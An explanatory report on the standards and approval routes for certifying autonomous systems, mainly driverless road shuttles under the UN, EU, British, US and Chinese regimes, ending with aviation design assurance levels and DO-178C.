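# Standards and assurance frameworks for certifying autonomous systems in safety-critical sectors

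## What it means to certify an autonomous system

An autonomous system makes decisions or takes actions without continuous human control. Driverless cars, some drones and some robots are examples. A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Before such a system is put to work, someone usually has to show that it is safe enough, and someone with the authority to do so has to accept the evidence. Certification is the formal end of that process, when an authorised body declares that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The aviation, rail and car industries have certified machines for decades, nearly always with a pilot or driver in charge of them.

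In a hypothetical example, a town wants to run 50 driverless shuttles. Each drives 100 km a day at up to 40 km/h, so the fleet covers 5,000 km a day, or about 1.8 million km a year if it runs every day. A developer builds the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. Another firm supplies the runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the driving software during operation and can override it. An operating company chooses the streets, maintains the vehicles and employs remote operators, who watch from a control room and can stop any shuttle.

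### Regulations, standards, assurance and certification

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines regulations as rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. Regulations are binding; parliaments and government agencies write them, and agencies and courts enforce them.

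A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that explains how to show compliance. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards, and engineers apply them. A standard is voluntary unless a regulation refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract. Fisher and colleagues note that regulators never use many of the vast number of standards available.

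Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system has a property such as safety. The developer does most of this work and usually produces a safety case, a structured argument, made up of claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim in the shuttle's safety case might be that the vehicle stops for pedestrians on the station road in daylight. The developer would support it with track tests, simulation results and an explanation of why those tests resemble the real road. A safety management system (SMS) is the set of processes that the organisation behind the product uses to find, control and review safety risks over the product's life. The United Nations rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to have an audited SMS, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

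Certification then turns all this into a decision, which Fisher and colleagues call a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former world association of accreditation bodies, repeats the ISO definition of certification as "third-party attestation", a statement by someone other than the maker or the buyer. ISO calls a maker's attestation of its own product a declaration. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces ISO's caution that the statement conveys assurance that the product fulfils the requirements but does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. If a certified shuttle injures someone, for example, the certificate does not settle who pays.

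### Describing the system

An assessor can judge a driverless vehicle safe only under given conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic in which its developer designed it to work. For the shuttles, the ODD might be twelve named streets at up to 40 km/h, without snow or dense fog.

When a trip cannot continue, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as stopped at the kerb. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the ADS and departure from the ODD among the reasons a trip may be unable to continue. Where the vehicle should stop is harder to prescribe. Under a proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking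 brake on, but how it does so depends on the situation and the vehicle's capabilities.

The common scale for how much a vehicle does by itself comes from the engineering society SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. The term "automated driving system" (ADS) applies only from Level 3 upwards.

| SAE level | What the system does | What remains for a human |
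|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes for a moment, at most | All the driving |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watching the road, ready to act at once |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD | Taking over on request |
| 4 | Performs the whole task within its ODD and reaches a minimal risk condition unaided | Nothing, within the ODD |
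| 5 | Performs the whole task wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The shuttles are Level 4. Fisher and colleagues distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope, meaning how much the system can do, and observe that designers often trade one for the other. A system with a higher level is therefore not necessarily more capable overall. The shuttles can feasibly run with no one in the driver's seat because their scope is limited to twelve streets.

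Two more terms come from older engineering practice. Functional safety is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electrical, electronic or software parts, such as a failed sensor or a program crash. An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function. On the shuttle, braking would get a high grade and the next-stop screen a low one or none. The grade is called a safety integrity level (SIL) in the general industrial standard IEC 61508, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in its automotive adaptation ISO 26262, and a design assurance level (DAL) in aviation. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, as aviation's counterpart to these two standards. IEC 61508 recommends mathematical methods of specification and checking at every level except the lowest.

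### Four routes to market

Type approval requires a public authority to approve a product before it is sold. The framework regulation of the European Union (2024) defines it as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant provisions. Once the authority approves the design, the manufacturer may build many copies. For driverless vehicles, the governing text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers, among other uses, vehicles that carry passengers in a predefined area or between fixed points, such as the town's shuttles. This route has so far been narrow because the small-series scheme limits registrations of each driverless type to 1,500 a year across the Union, though that is far more than the town's fifty shuttles. The European Commission's *Commission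 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit, starting with automated valet parking.

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares conformity first, and the authority acts afterwards if the declaration proves wrong. The United States handles vehicles this way. The *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains that the manufacturer, not the agency, certifies that a vehicle meets every applicable federal safety standard. The manufacturer must take "reasonable care" in doing so and risks civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation. Which standards apply depends on the vehicle's class. The low-speed class has a limit of 40 km/h, which suits the shuttle, but passengers would soon take it over the class's loaded weight limit of 1,361 kg. If the shuttle had room for more than ten people, it would count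 as a bus.

The type-approval system and the American system are more alike than the American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, implies by calling the first "verify-but-trust" and the second "trust-but verify". The American agency has run compliance tests since 1968, and in Europe, member states must now spot-check vehicles they have already approved, according to the German carmakers' association VDA.

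Most machines other than vehicles and aircraft go through product conformity assessment, which covers testing, inspection and several forms of certification. An ISO committee writes the standards for carrying these out (ISO, 2020). The maker of a mobile robot that fetches things for people at home, for example, can test it against the safety requirements for personal care robots in ISO 13482, or hire a laboratory to do so. To sell the robot in the European Union, the maker draws up a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. No ministry has to approve each model, but for some kinds of higher-risk machinery an independent body must first examine the product.

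Authorising an operation means deciding whether a particular operator may run a particular system in a particular place. European type approval deliberately leaves this decision open, and the European Commission's regulation states that member states keep the right to regulate the operation of driverless vehicles in traffic and in local transport services. Germany uses this right. According to Kizilirmak (2026) in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, German law already permits robotaxis in principle, but the area of operation needs its own approval. In June 2026, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies used a research car in Berlin to simulate the road drive for such an approval, an event that AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* compared to a robotaxi taking its driving test.

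One fleet may therefore need more than one approval. In Germany, the town's shuttles would need approval for both the vehicle and the streets. Testing permits are separate from these approvals, though headlines blur the distinction. *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* (Huang, 2026) reports that Germany's motor transport authority gave Momenta a nationwide permit for Level 4 vehicles. The permit allows the company to test there, but not to sell a service.

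### Three assumptions that autonomy breaks

All four routes grew up around machines that differ from the shuttle in ways nobody needed to write down.

Older schemes assume that a human is there to catch failures. In car engineering, ISO 26262 builds this assumption into how hazards are graded. Engineers consider how bad the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. The last factor is called controllability, and a hazard that an ordinary driver can easily control gets a lower integrity level. A car with no driver does not qualify for that reduction, so *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) aims to rework the factor.

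Under the European regulation, a remote intervention operator may ask the automated driving system (ADS) to bring the vehicle to a safe stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but must not drive. At 40 km/h, a shuttle travels 11 metres every second. If the operator takes three seconds to notice a danger and press the button, the shuttle travels 33 metres before the command leaves the control room. A remote operator can therefore help a shuttle stuck behind a delivery van, but cannot react in time when a child runs into the road.

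The next assumption is that engineers can specify the behaviour fully in advance. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, control engineers have traditionally defined a set of safe states and guaranteed that the system never leaves it under nominal conditions. This works if someone can define that set. For a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The network learns a rule from examples the developer supplies, so an assessor has no written specification to check that rule against. Hazard analysis has a similar problem. According to Fisher and colleagues, it often assumes that the possible hazards are finite in number and that analysts can identify them all beforehand. Neither is likely on an open street. Recordings of past trips are of limited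 help because they support conclusions about those trips but not about others.

Finally, the schemes assume that the design stays fixed after approval. A type approval covers a single type, and under European law vehicles belong to the same type only if they do not differ in essential aspects of the ADS. Yet the shuttle's developer will want to release new software, perhaps every few weeks. Some systems also keep learning in service and acquire behaviours that no assessor has seen. The European regulation provides for an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, so that an authority can at least tell which version is on the road. Existing standards serve vehicles that depend on remote computing less well. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* finds that none of the established standards was written with such systems in mind, and that nobody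 has yet worked out how evidence about updates should count towards an integrity level. Even if the software does not change, new hazards can arise, for example if the town opens a school on the route.

### Reliability, safety and responsibility

Reliability is how often a system performs as required, and safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Fisher and colleagues define reliable software as software that consistently meets its requirements, but they then explain this as making good decisions in all situations, which includes much of safety. Keeping the two separate is better because a system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if those requirements are wrong.

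Suppose the shuttle's requirements are to keep to 40 km/h and to brake for any person in its path within half a second of that person coming into view. It meets both every time. Then a child steps out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead. The shuttle travels 5.6 metres in the half second before it brakes. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 12.3 metres, so it would take about 18 metres to stop. It hits the child at roughly 32 km/h, although no part failed and its reliability record is perfect. If the requirements had included slowing to 20 km/h beside parked cars, the shuttle would have stopped in 6 metres.

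Functional safety does not cover this crash, since no fault occurred. The European Commission uses a separate term, operational safety, for hazards that arise without a system fault, such as missed detections, fog, low sun and the foreseeable errors of other road users. In the car industry's standards, ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 covers what *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls functional insufficiencies. Whether the risk was acceptable is a further judgement. Under European law, risk is unreasonable when it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, so that judgement depends partly on whether the town's bus drivers slow down on that street.

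A system can also be unreliable but fairly safe. An example is a shuttle whose monitor stops it for every drifting plastic bag, although another vehicle could hit it from behind when it stops.

Responsibility belongs to people and organisations, and it has two senses. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty or task assigned before the event, while backward-looking responsibility is what others attribute to a party after an outcome, for having caused it or failed to prevent it. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) connects the first with reliability and the second with legality. Regulators sometimes specify who holds a duty. The new European rules for valet parking make the manufacturer alone responsible for meeting the technical requirements, whoever runs the car park. Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of the child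 and the parked cars. The developer wrote the speed requirement, but the operating company chose the street. The monitor's supplier delivered a component that enforced the limits it was given. The remote operator could in principle stop any vehicle, but had less than one second between the child stepping into view and the impact.

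## Getting a driverless road vehicle approved

Long before the child stepped out, the developer wrote the rule that let the shuttle pass parked cars at 40 km/h. During approval, someone outside the company can read that rule and object to it. Countries differ in who reads it and whether they do so before the shuttles carry passengers.

### The United Nations rules and their legal status

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, voted for two texts on automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains why there are two. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998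 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. The regulation is a template that each country may write into its own law. The two texts have largely the same technical content, and both cover systems from SAE Level 3 upwards.

In early December 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, and nobody can obtain an approval under it. News reports in June described the rules as adopted, and UN News expected them to enter into force in roughly a month, but that was premature for the UN regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If more than one-fifth object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it is adopted and enters into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will not bind a party that has objected or given notice that it does not intend to apply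 it yet.

The GTR needed only the vote. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement should then begin incorporating all or part of the text, or tell WP.29 in writing why it cannot. This obligation is weak, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations, though American regulators may still borrow its idea of what counts as good evidence.

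The working groups are also writing a third document, which will explain the requirements and give examples without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for WP.29 to consider the guidance in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. The regulation could therefore be in force for some weeks before authorities have an agreed interpretation of it.

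### Preparing the application

The shuttle's developer could apply under the UN regulation once it is in force. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so the shuttle qualifies whether or not it counts as a bus.

The authority first examines the company. The developer needs an audited safety management system that covers development, production, deployment and the years in service. The system must also cover suppliers, so the developer would have to show how it passes safety requirements to the firm that makes the runtime monitor and how it would learn of a defect there. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that overseeing suppliers is hard in a supply chain with many tiers, where contracts and trade secrets limit what a manufacturer can see. It also complained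 that the January draft of the GTR did not specify how often audits should take place or what qualifications auditors need. The Alliance could not tell whether an audit under an existing standard such as ISO 26262 would count, or whether one country would accept another's audit.

The developer then describes the operational design domain (ODD), which covers geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other traffic the vehicle will meet. A list of separate limits may be too crude, because it would hide how one limit depends on another. The shuttles, for example, might be fit for 40 km/h on dry cobbles but only 25 km/h on wet ones. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs also deals with links between the attributes of an ODD and their values.

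The description has to be updated as the city changes. If the town wants to add a thirteenth street, the developer will hope to avoid a full new approval, and the Alliance asked for a procedure that would let manufacturers do so after "incremental adjustments". That is reasonable if the new street is like the other twelve, but less so if it has a school on it, because the traffic would then include many more children than was assumed in the approved evidence.

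In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI and animals, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". In the discussion, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), experts pointed out that an annex already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects. They deferred the proposal to a later meeting.

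Evidence of how the vehicle drives comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can test thousands of versions of a child stepping out between parked cars, which nobody could stage on a track. The results are only useful if the simulated brakes, cameras and road surface behave like the real ones, so the developer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and identify their limits. One way to check the tools is to stage a few of the same events on a track, perhaps with a dummy in place of the child, and compare the stopping distances.

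The Alliance accepts the mix of three kinds of test but calls the rules on simulation "extremely prescriptive", because they cover the qualifications of individual staff who use the tools. The objection has some force, since a well-qualified engineer can still build a poor model of wet cobbles, and comparing the model with track results would expose the error whoever had made it. But an authority cannot repeat every comparison and needs some reason to trust those it does not see.

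Developers still largely have to make their own case for how much testing is enough. A European Commission proposal removed references to sample sizes and statistical methods from the draft guidance for tests of how the system falls back to a safe state. It encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and how many it used. Another Commission proposal suggests judging coverage by the combination of operating environment, driving skills involved, type of scenario and rules of the road. It notes that none of these four can document coverage alone.

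When tests involve people, the Commission wants participants who resemble the expected users, not just engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants to recruit. A test of emergency stops on the town's shuttles would need standing passengers, some of them elderly and some with pushchairs.

The framework's treatment of learning in service bears on the previous section's list of assumptions that autonomy breaks. Sandhu and colleagues report that the framework assumes a vehicle's software does not change its driving behaviour by learning on the road, and they treat this as a prohibition. The developer may still train a new version on recordings from the fleet and release it through the software update processes that the framework also requires.

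The other is the human backup. The vehicles must support remote termination, so that someone can shut the system down from a distance and keep it off until it is authorised again. But the working group that drafted the rules lists remote assistance among the subjects the first versions do not address. Draft guidance mentions remote intervention as one way for a shuttle to follow instructions, such as those of a police officer waving it off a street. The developer would be prudent to cover the control room in its own safety case, including how many shuttles one operator can watch and what happens when the connection fails.

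### Requirements without thresholds

The GTR's performance requirements are qualitative. In the January draft, the system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It "shall comply with traffic rules", and its driving "shall not cause collisions". Where it cannot avoid a collision, it must aim to reduce the severity. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. According to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that both texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

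The Alliance supported adopting the GTR but criticized this part of it. It objected that the draft neither defines the competent and careful driver baseline nor explains how anyone would demonstrate that a system matches it. In support, it quoted NHTSA's own acknowledgment that the data and methods for such performance standards "do not yet exist". The Alliance also considers the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can be blocked, people are unpredictable and physics limits braking. It would prefer to rely on the principle that the system must be free of unreasonable risk.

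That would make the rule less absolute, but compliance would be hardly easier to measure. An assessor who cannot say how a careful driver would behave on a given street will also struggle to say which risks on that street are unreasonable. The Alliance's longer-term suggestion of metrics and acceptance criteria for defined scenarios would help more, although it would require agreement on the scenarios.

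According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the draft guidance for now treats the careful driver as a general comparator and leaves the manufacturer to work out what that means. The manufacturer should explain how it did so, taking national differences into account. A British proposal of May 2026, also in GlobalAutoRegs, names two approaches, which compare the system either with a reference driver or with the behaviour expected of a good driver. The later guidance gives examples of both and does not presume that either is better.

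The choice between the two methods can decide whether the shuttle passes. If the developer models a reference driver who travels at the permitted 40 km/h and takes one second to react, that driver covers 11 metres before braking and hits the child who steps out 10 metres ahead at full speed. The shuttle reacts in half a second and hits the child at about 32 km/h, so it beats the reference driver and passes. If the developer instead specifies that a careful driver slows to 20 km/h beside parked cars where children may be hidden, the shuttle fails for driving too fast, even before a child appears. It would also fail against a reference driver who slowed down, so the assumption about speed matters more than which method the developer uses.

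An assessor therefore needs to examine how the manufacturer built its model of a careful driver at least as closely as the test results. Crash statistics need the same scrutiny. The guidance warns that data on a population of drivers must be properly selected and interpreted. National figures that include motorways would be a poor baseline for twelve streets in a town centre.

The word "cause" also needs interpretation, which SAE's proposed guidance handles through investigation. If the system is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's own tests, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the factors responsible. After approval, the law of the country where a collision happens applies. This approach is more workable than an outright ban, and it would probably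 catch the shuttle's speed rule if the event with the child happened on a test track.

A vehicle can also fail by driving too cautiously, because the rules prohibit unreasonable disruption of traffic. A shuttle that stops for every plastic bag could breach them. Britain proposed clarifying that vehicles may still interact with traffic in ordinary ways that make others adjust their speed, such as joining a main road or waiting to turn.

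### The authority's assessment

All this evidence goes into the safety case, which a type approval authority reviews under the UN regulation. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may review it, depending on the country (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The assessor can also run confirmatory tests, which check a sample of the manufacturer's claims. Draft guidance lets the assessor choose scenarios based on the system description and safety claims, and place them inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Some of these tests may be virtual if the simulation can handle them. For the shuttle, an assessor might test the station road in daylight, then as fog thickens to the ODD's limit, and finally in dense fog, when the shuttle should no longer continue its trip. A shuttle that performs well in good weather but fails to detect that it has left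 its ODD should not pass.

The Alliance objects that the January draft of the GTR sets no time limit for the review at this stage and provides no procedure for settling disagreements and no appeal. The draft also calls for an independent review of the safety case, but does not specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer, or who is responsible if a reviewer approves a case that later proves wrong. The Alliance also says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposes. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it opposes any review before sale in the United States. Still, a shortage of qualified assessors would be a serious weakness in a system that replaces fixed tests with expert judgement.

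Under mutual recognition, if one country approves the shuttle's driving system, the others that apply the regulation are expected to accept the approval. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competence of approval authorities applied to authorities that only receive an approval, and Britain answered that it applied only to those that grant one. This division of work is sensible, but an error by the granting authority can affect every country that relies on its approval. A manufacturer could also be tempted to apply in the country where it expects the least demanding review.

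According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group that drafted the UN rules has asked for a mandate for a second phase, which would include at least two rounds of amendments and deliver the final drafts by January 2029. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

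### The European Union's own regulation

Until the UN regulation is in force, the shuttle's developer can apply under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which is narrower in scope. Apart from automated valet parking, it covers only services in a set area or on a set route, so it does not cover a privately owned car that drives itself on any motorway.

The March 2026 amendment left passenger shuttles subject to the small-series limit of 1,500 vehicles a year, which matters to a manufacturer that hopes to supply a hundred towns.

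The EU procedure resembles the UN one, with an audit of the safety management system, a safety concept, tests and in-service reports. It gives the manufacturer less freedom over what to test. According to its recitals, the EU regulation sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must use. It also sets criteria for assessing simulation results and whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios and hazards.

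The European text also uses a different benchmark, comparing the vehicle with a manually driven service rather than a careful driver. The 2022 regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. If the town's shuttles average 15 km/h including stops, the fleet runs for about 122,000 hours a year, which would mean one death in roughly eighty years. No test programme could confirm that rate before approval by driving alone. The figure is more useful as a target against which the developer must justify its assumptions.

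People disagree about whether present-day traffic is a good enough benchmark. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, argued in its comments on a draft of the European rules that using old national averages across different types of vehicle could make safety worse. It gave the example of valet parking, because national crash figures are a poor guide to safety in car parks. ETSC wants the benchmark to use recent data for the service and area in question, and driverless vehicles to have to be safer than drivers there are now. It argues that the Union has set targets for reducing deaths, and that a technology that only matches today's drivers would not help to meet them.

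Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon after adoption. The careful-driver comparison would then apply to the manufacturer in Europe too.

### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary applies a self-driving test when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. A vehicle passes if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances where it is meant to drive itself. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

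The town's shuttles might not meet the Act's definition of autonomous travel, which requires that nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. If the remote operators' job is to press the button when a shuttle misjudges a pedestrian, the shuttle arguably does not meet the definition, however well it drives. If their job is to help stranded vehicles and passengers, it can. The operating company would therefore have to define the job clearly.

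The Act leaves the meaning of "safely" to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must prepare. The government published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The choice of safety standard behind the draft dates back to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which considered three options.

The first standard requires the vehicle to be as safe as a competent and careful driver. It is familiar because British criminal law already judges dangerous and careless driving against such a driver. It also does not excuse a mistake just because many human drivers would have made it. However, no register of competent and careful drivers exists, so nobody can simply look up their crash rate.

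The second standard is a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. It is stricter about blame, and it suits a machine that does not get drunk or look at a phone. But it largely leaves out accidents that others cause. The child in the earlier example stepped out without looking, so a developer could argue that the shuttle was not at fault, even though approaching more slowly would have prevented the collision. Investigators would also have to agree on who was at fault in each accident before anyone could count it.

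A vehicle meets the third standard if it is safer than the average human driver. This standard is the easiest to compare with crash statistics, and it would let useful vehicles onto the road earliest. If they are safer than the drivers they replace, every year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. However, the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a vehicle could meet the standard and still drive in ways that would get a sober person prosecuted.

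Some respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation considered all three standards too low. Others raised the fair distribution of risk, or insisted that a standard must be measurable. The fairness concern applies to any standard based only on total harm, because a fleet could injure fewer people overall than human drivers do and still be worse at detecting wheelchair users.

Parliament chose the first standard as a minimum. The safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim has some of the appeal of the average-driver standard because it concerns the effect on everyone, but a good overall safety record does not excuse careless driving. The wording is almost the same as in the UN rules, so a manufacturer may be able to use much of the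 same evidence for both, although proving how a vehicle compares with human drivers is as hard in Britain as anywhere else.

### Self-certification and exemptions in the United States

In the United States, the developer of the shuttles would itself certify that they meet federal safety standards, and would not need an authority to approve a safety case before selling them. Those standards contain no general test of how well a system drives. By law they must be objective and practicable, so "competent and careful" would be a poor federal standard. States and cities may still impose conditions on the service.

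Many US federal standards were written for vehicles with a driver, so a shuttle without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors may be unable to comply. WP.29 dealt with the same problem by amending about 90 of its older regulations to accompany the new ones. An American manufacturer whose vehicle cannot comply has to ask NHTSA for an exemption, usually under its Part 555 rules. For an innovative vehicle, the manufacturer typically has to show that the exempted design is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months, and NHTSA can attach conditions to it.

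NHTSA granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020, to Nuro, whose small delivery vehicle carried no people and was limited to 25 mph (40 km/h). The agency excused the vehicle from requirements for mirrors, a windscreen and part of the rear camera display, but required regular reports on how the vehicles operated. In 2025 the agency announced a faster procedure with operating terms that can change as experience with a fleet grows, which makes an exemption more like a supervised licence than a one-off decision. A town might, for example, start with daytime service on four streets and add the rest later.

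Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, shows what can happen when NHTSA doubts a manufacturer's self-certification. In 2022, Zoox declared that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met all the federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation, which it closed in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstration rides. Zoox agreed to remove its statements of compliance from the vehicles. A commercial service needed a separate application under Part 555.

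To fill the gap in the standards, SAE International plans a performance standard for automated driving. If it contains tests with clear results, NHTSA could refer to the standard in a federal rule. The Alliance suggested a softer option, in which NHTSA would assess vehicles through its consumer rating programme and other countries might recognise the result.

Two bills would bring the safety case into federal law. One is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. According to Sidley, it aims to clarify and widen NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and to replace the current state-by-state rules with a federal framework. The other, the BUILD America 250 bill, has its own safety-case clause. A bill approved by a House committee must still pass both the full House and the Senate.

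Critics object that manufacturers would not routinely have to submit the safety case to NHTSA, which might then read it only after someone had been hurt. The Alliance would probably reply, as in its comments on the GTR, that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical staff to approve safety cases before sale, and that long reviews would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. It would let the agency check documents, carry out audits and concentrate on vehicles already on the road. It also fears that detailed safety files would reveal trade secrets and help plaintiffs.

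The reply is a stronger argument against compulsory approval than against compulsory submission. Even if an agency left most of the safety cases it received unread, it would have a dated record of what each manufacturer claimed before deployment and could compare it with what the fleet then did. For instance, the agency could check the shuttle's file to see whether the developer had considered hidden children when it chose 40 km/h.

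### China's planned standard

China took part in writing the GTR and is preparing a mandatory national standard. Its representative told the working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the GTR draft but add further and more detailed provisions to suit the country's regulatory system. The added detail would answer part of the Alliance's complaint about vagueness, because detailed provisions are easier to test against, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to prepare for the listed situations first. A developer that wants to sell the same shuttle in Europe and China could probably reuse its safety management system and much of its safety case, but should expect extra tests.

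### Who judges the evidence

| Route | Who judges | When | Against what criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (still a draft) | A type approval authority, whose decision other parties recognise | Before sale | At least the level of a competent and careful human driver, without unreasonable risk |
| GTR 26 | An authority or assessor, if a country puts the text into its law | As national law provides | The same |
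| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | A national type approval authority | Before sale | No higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service |
| Britain's self-driving test | The transport secretary | Before authorisation as self-driving | Safe and legal travel without a human monitor, with careful and competent drivers as the minimum |
| US self-certification | The manufacturer, with NHTSA able to investigate | The manufacturer before sale, NHTSA usually afterwards | The federal safety standards, which include no general test of driving |
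| US exemption under Part 555 | NHTSA | Before sale of the exempted vehicles | Typically, overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle |
| China's planned standard | The Chinese authorities | As the national system provides | Requirements based on the GTR, with more detail |

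## Getting autonomous functions approved in aircraft, ships and trains

Aviation has numerical safety targets, which the new road rules lack. On a large aeroplane, a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people aboard, must have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-ten-million rate equally among them.

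### How severity sets the target and the rigour

For each aircraft function, engineers work out what would happen if it stopped or gave a wrong output. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the safety engineer then sets a maximum probability for each failure based on its severity. Severity also determines the design assurance level (DAL), aviation's integrity level. The figures below apply to large aeroplanes.

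| Severity of the failure | Target per flight hour | DAL | What software tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion | A | Every condition that can change a decision in the code |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | B | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | Below 1 in 1,000, for reference | D | The main requirements only |
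| No safety effect | None | E | Nothing |

The probabilities suit parts that break at random. But if a programmer misreads a requirement, the software makes the same mistake every time the situation arises, and nobody can calculate beforehand how likely the misreading was. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, therefore sets objectives for how developers write and check the code (71 at level A and 26 at level D) instead of assigning a failure rate, and authorities accept that rigour as a substitute.

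Much of the rigour comes from tracing code and tests back to requirements. Suppose a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 150 metres with its wheels up. The developer breaks this requirement into more detailed ones, writes code for each and records which lines serve which requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which lines the tests execute. A line that no test executes may do something the requirements don't call for, so the developer must explain or remove it.

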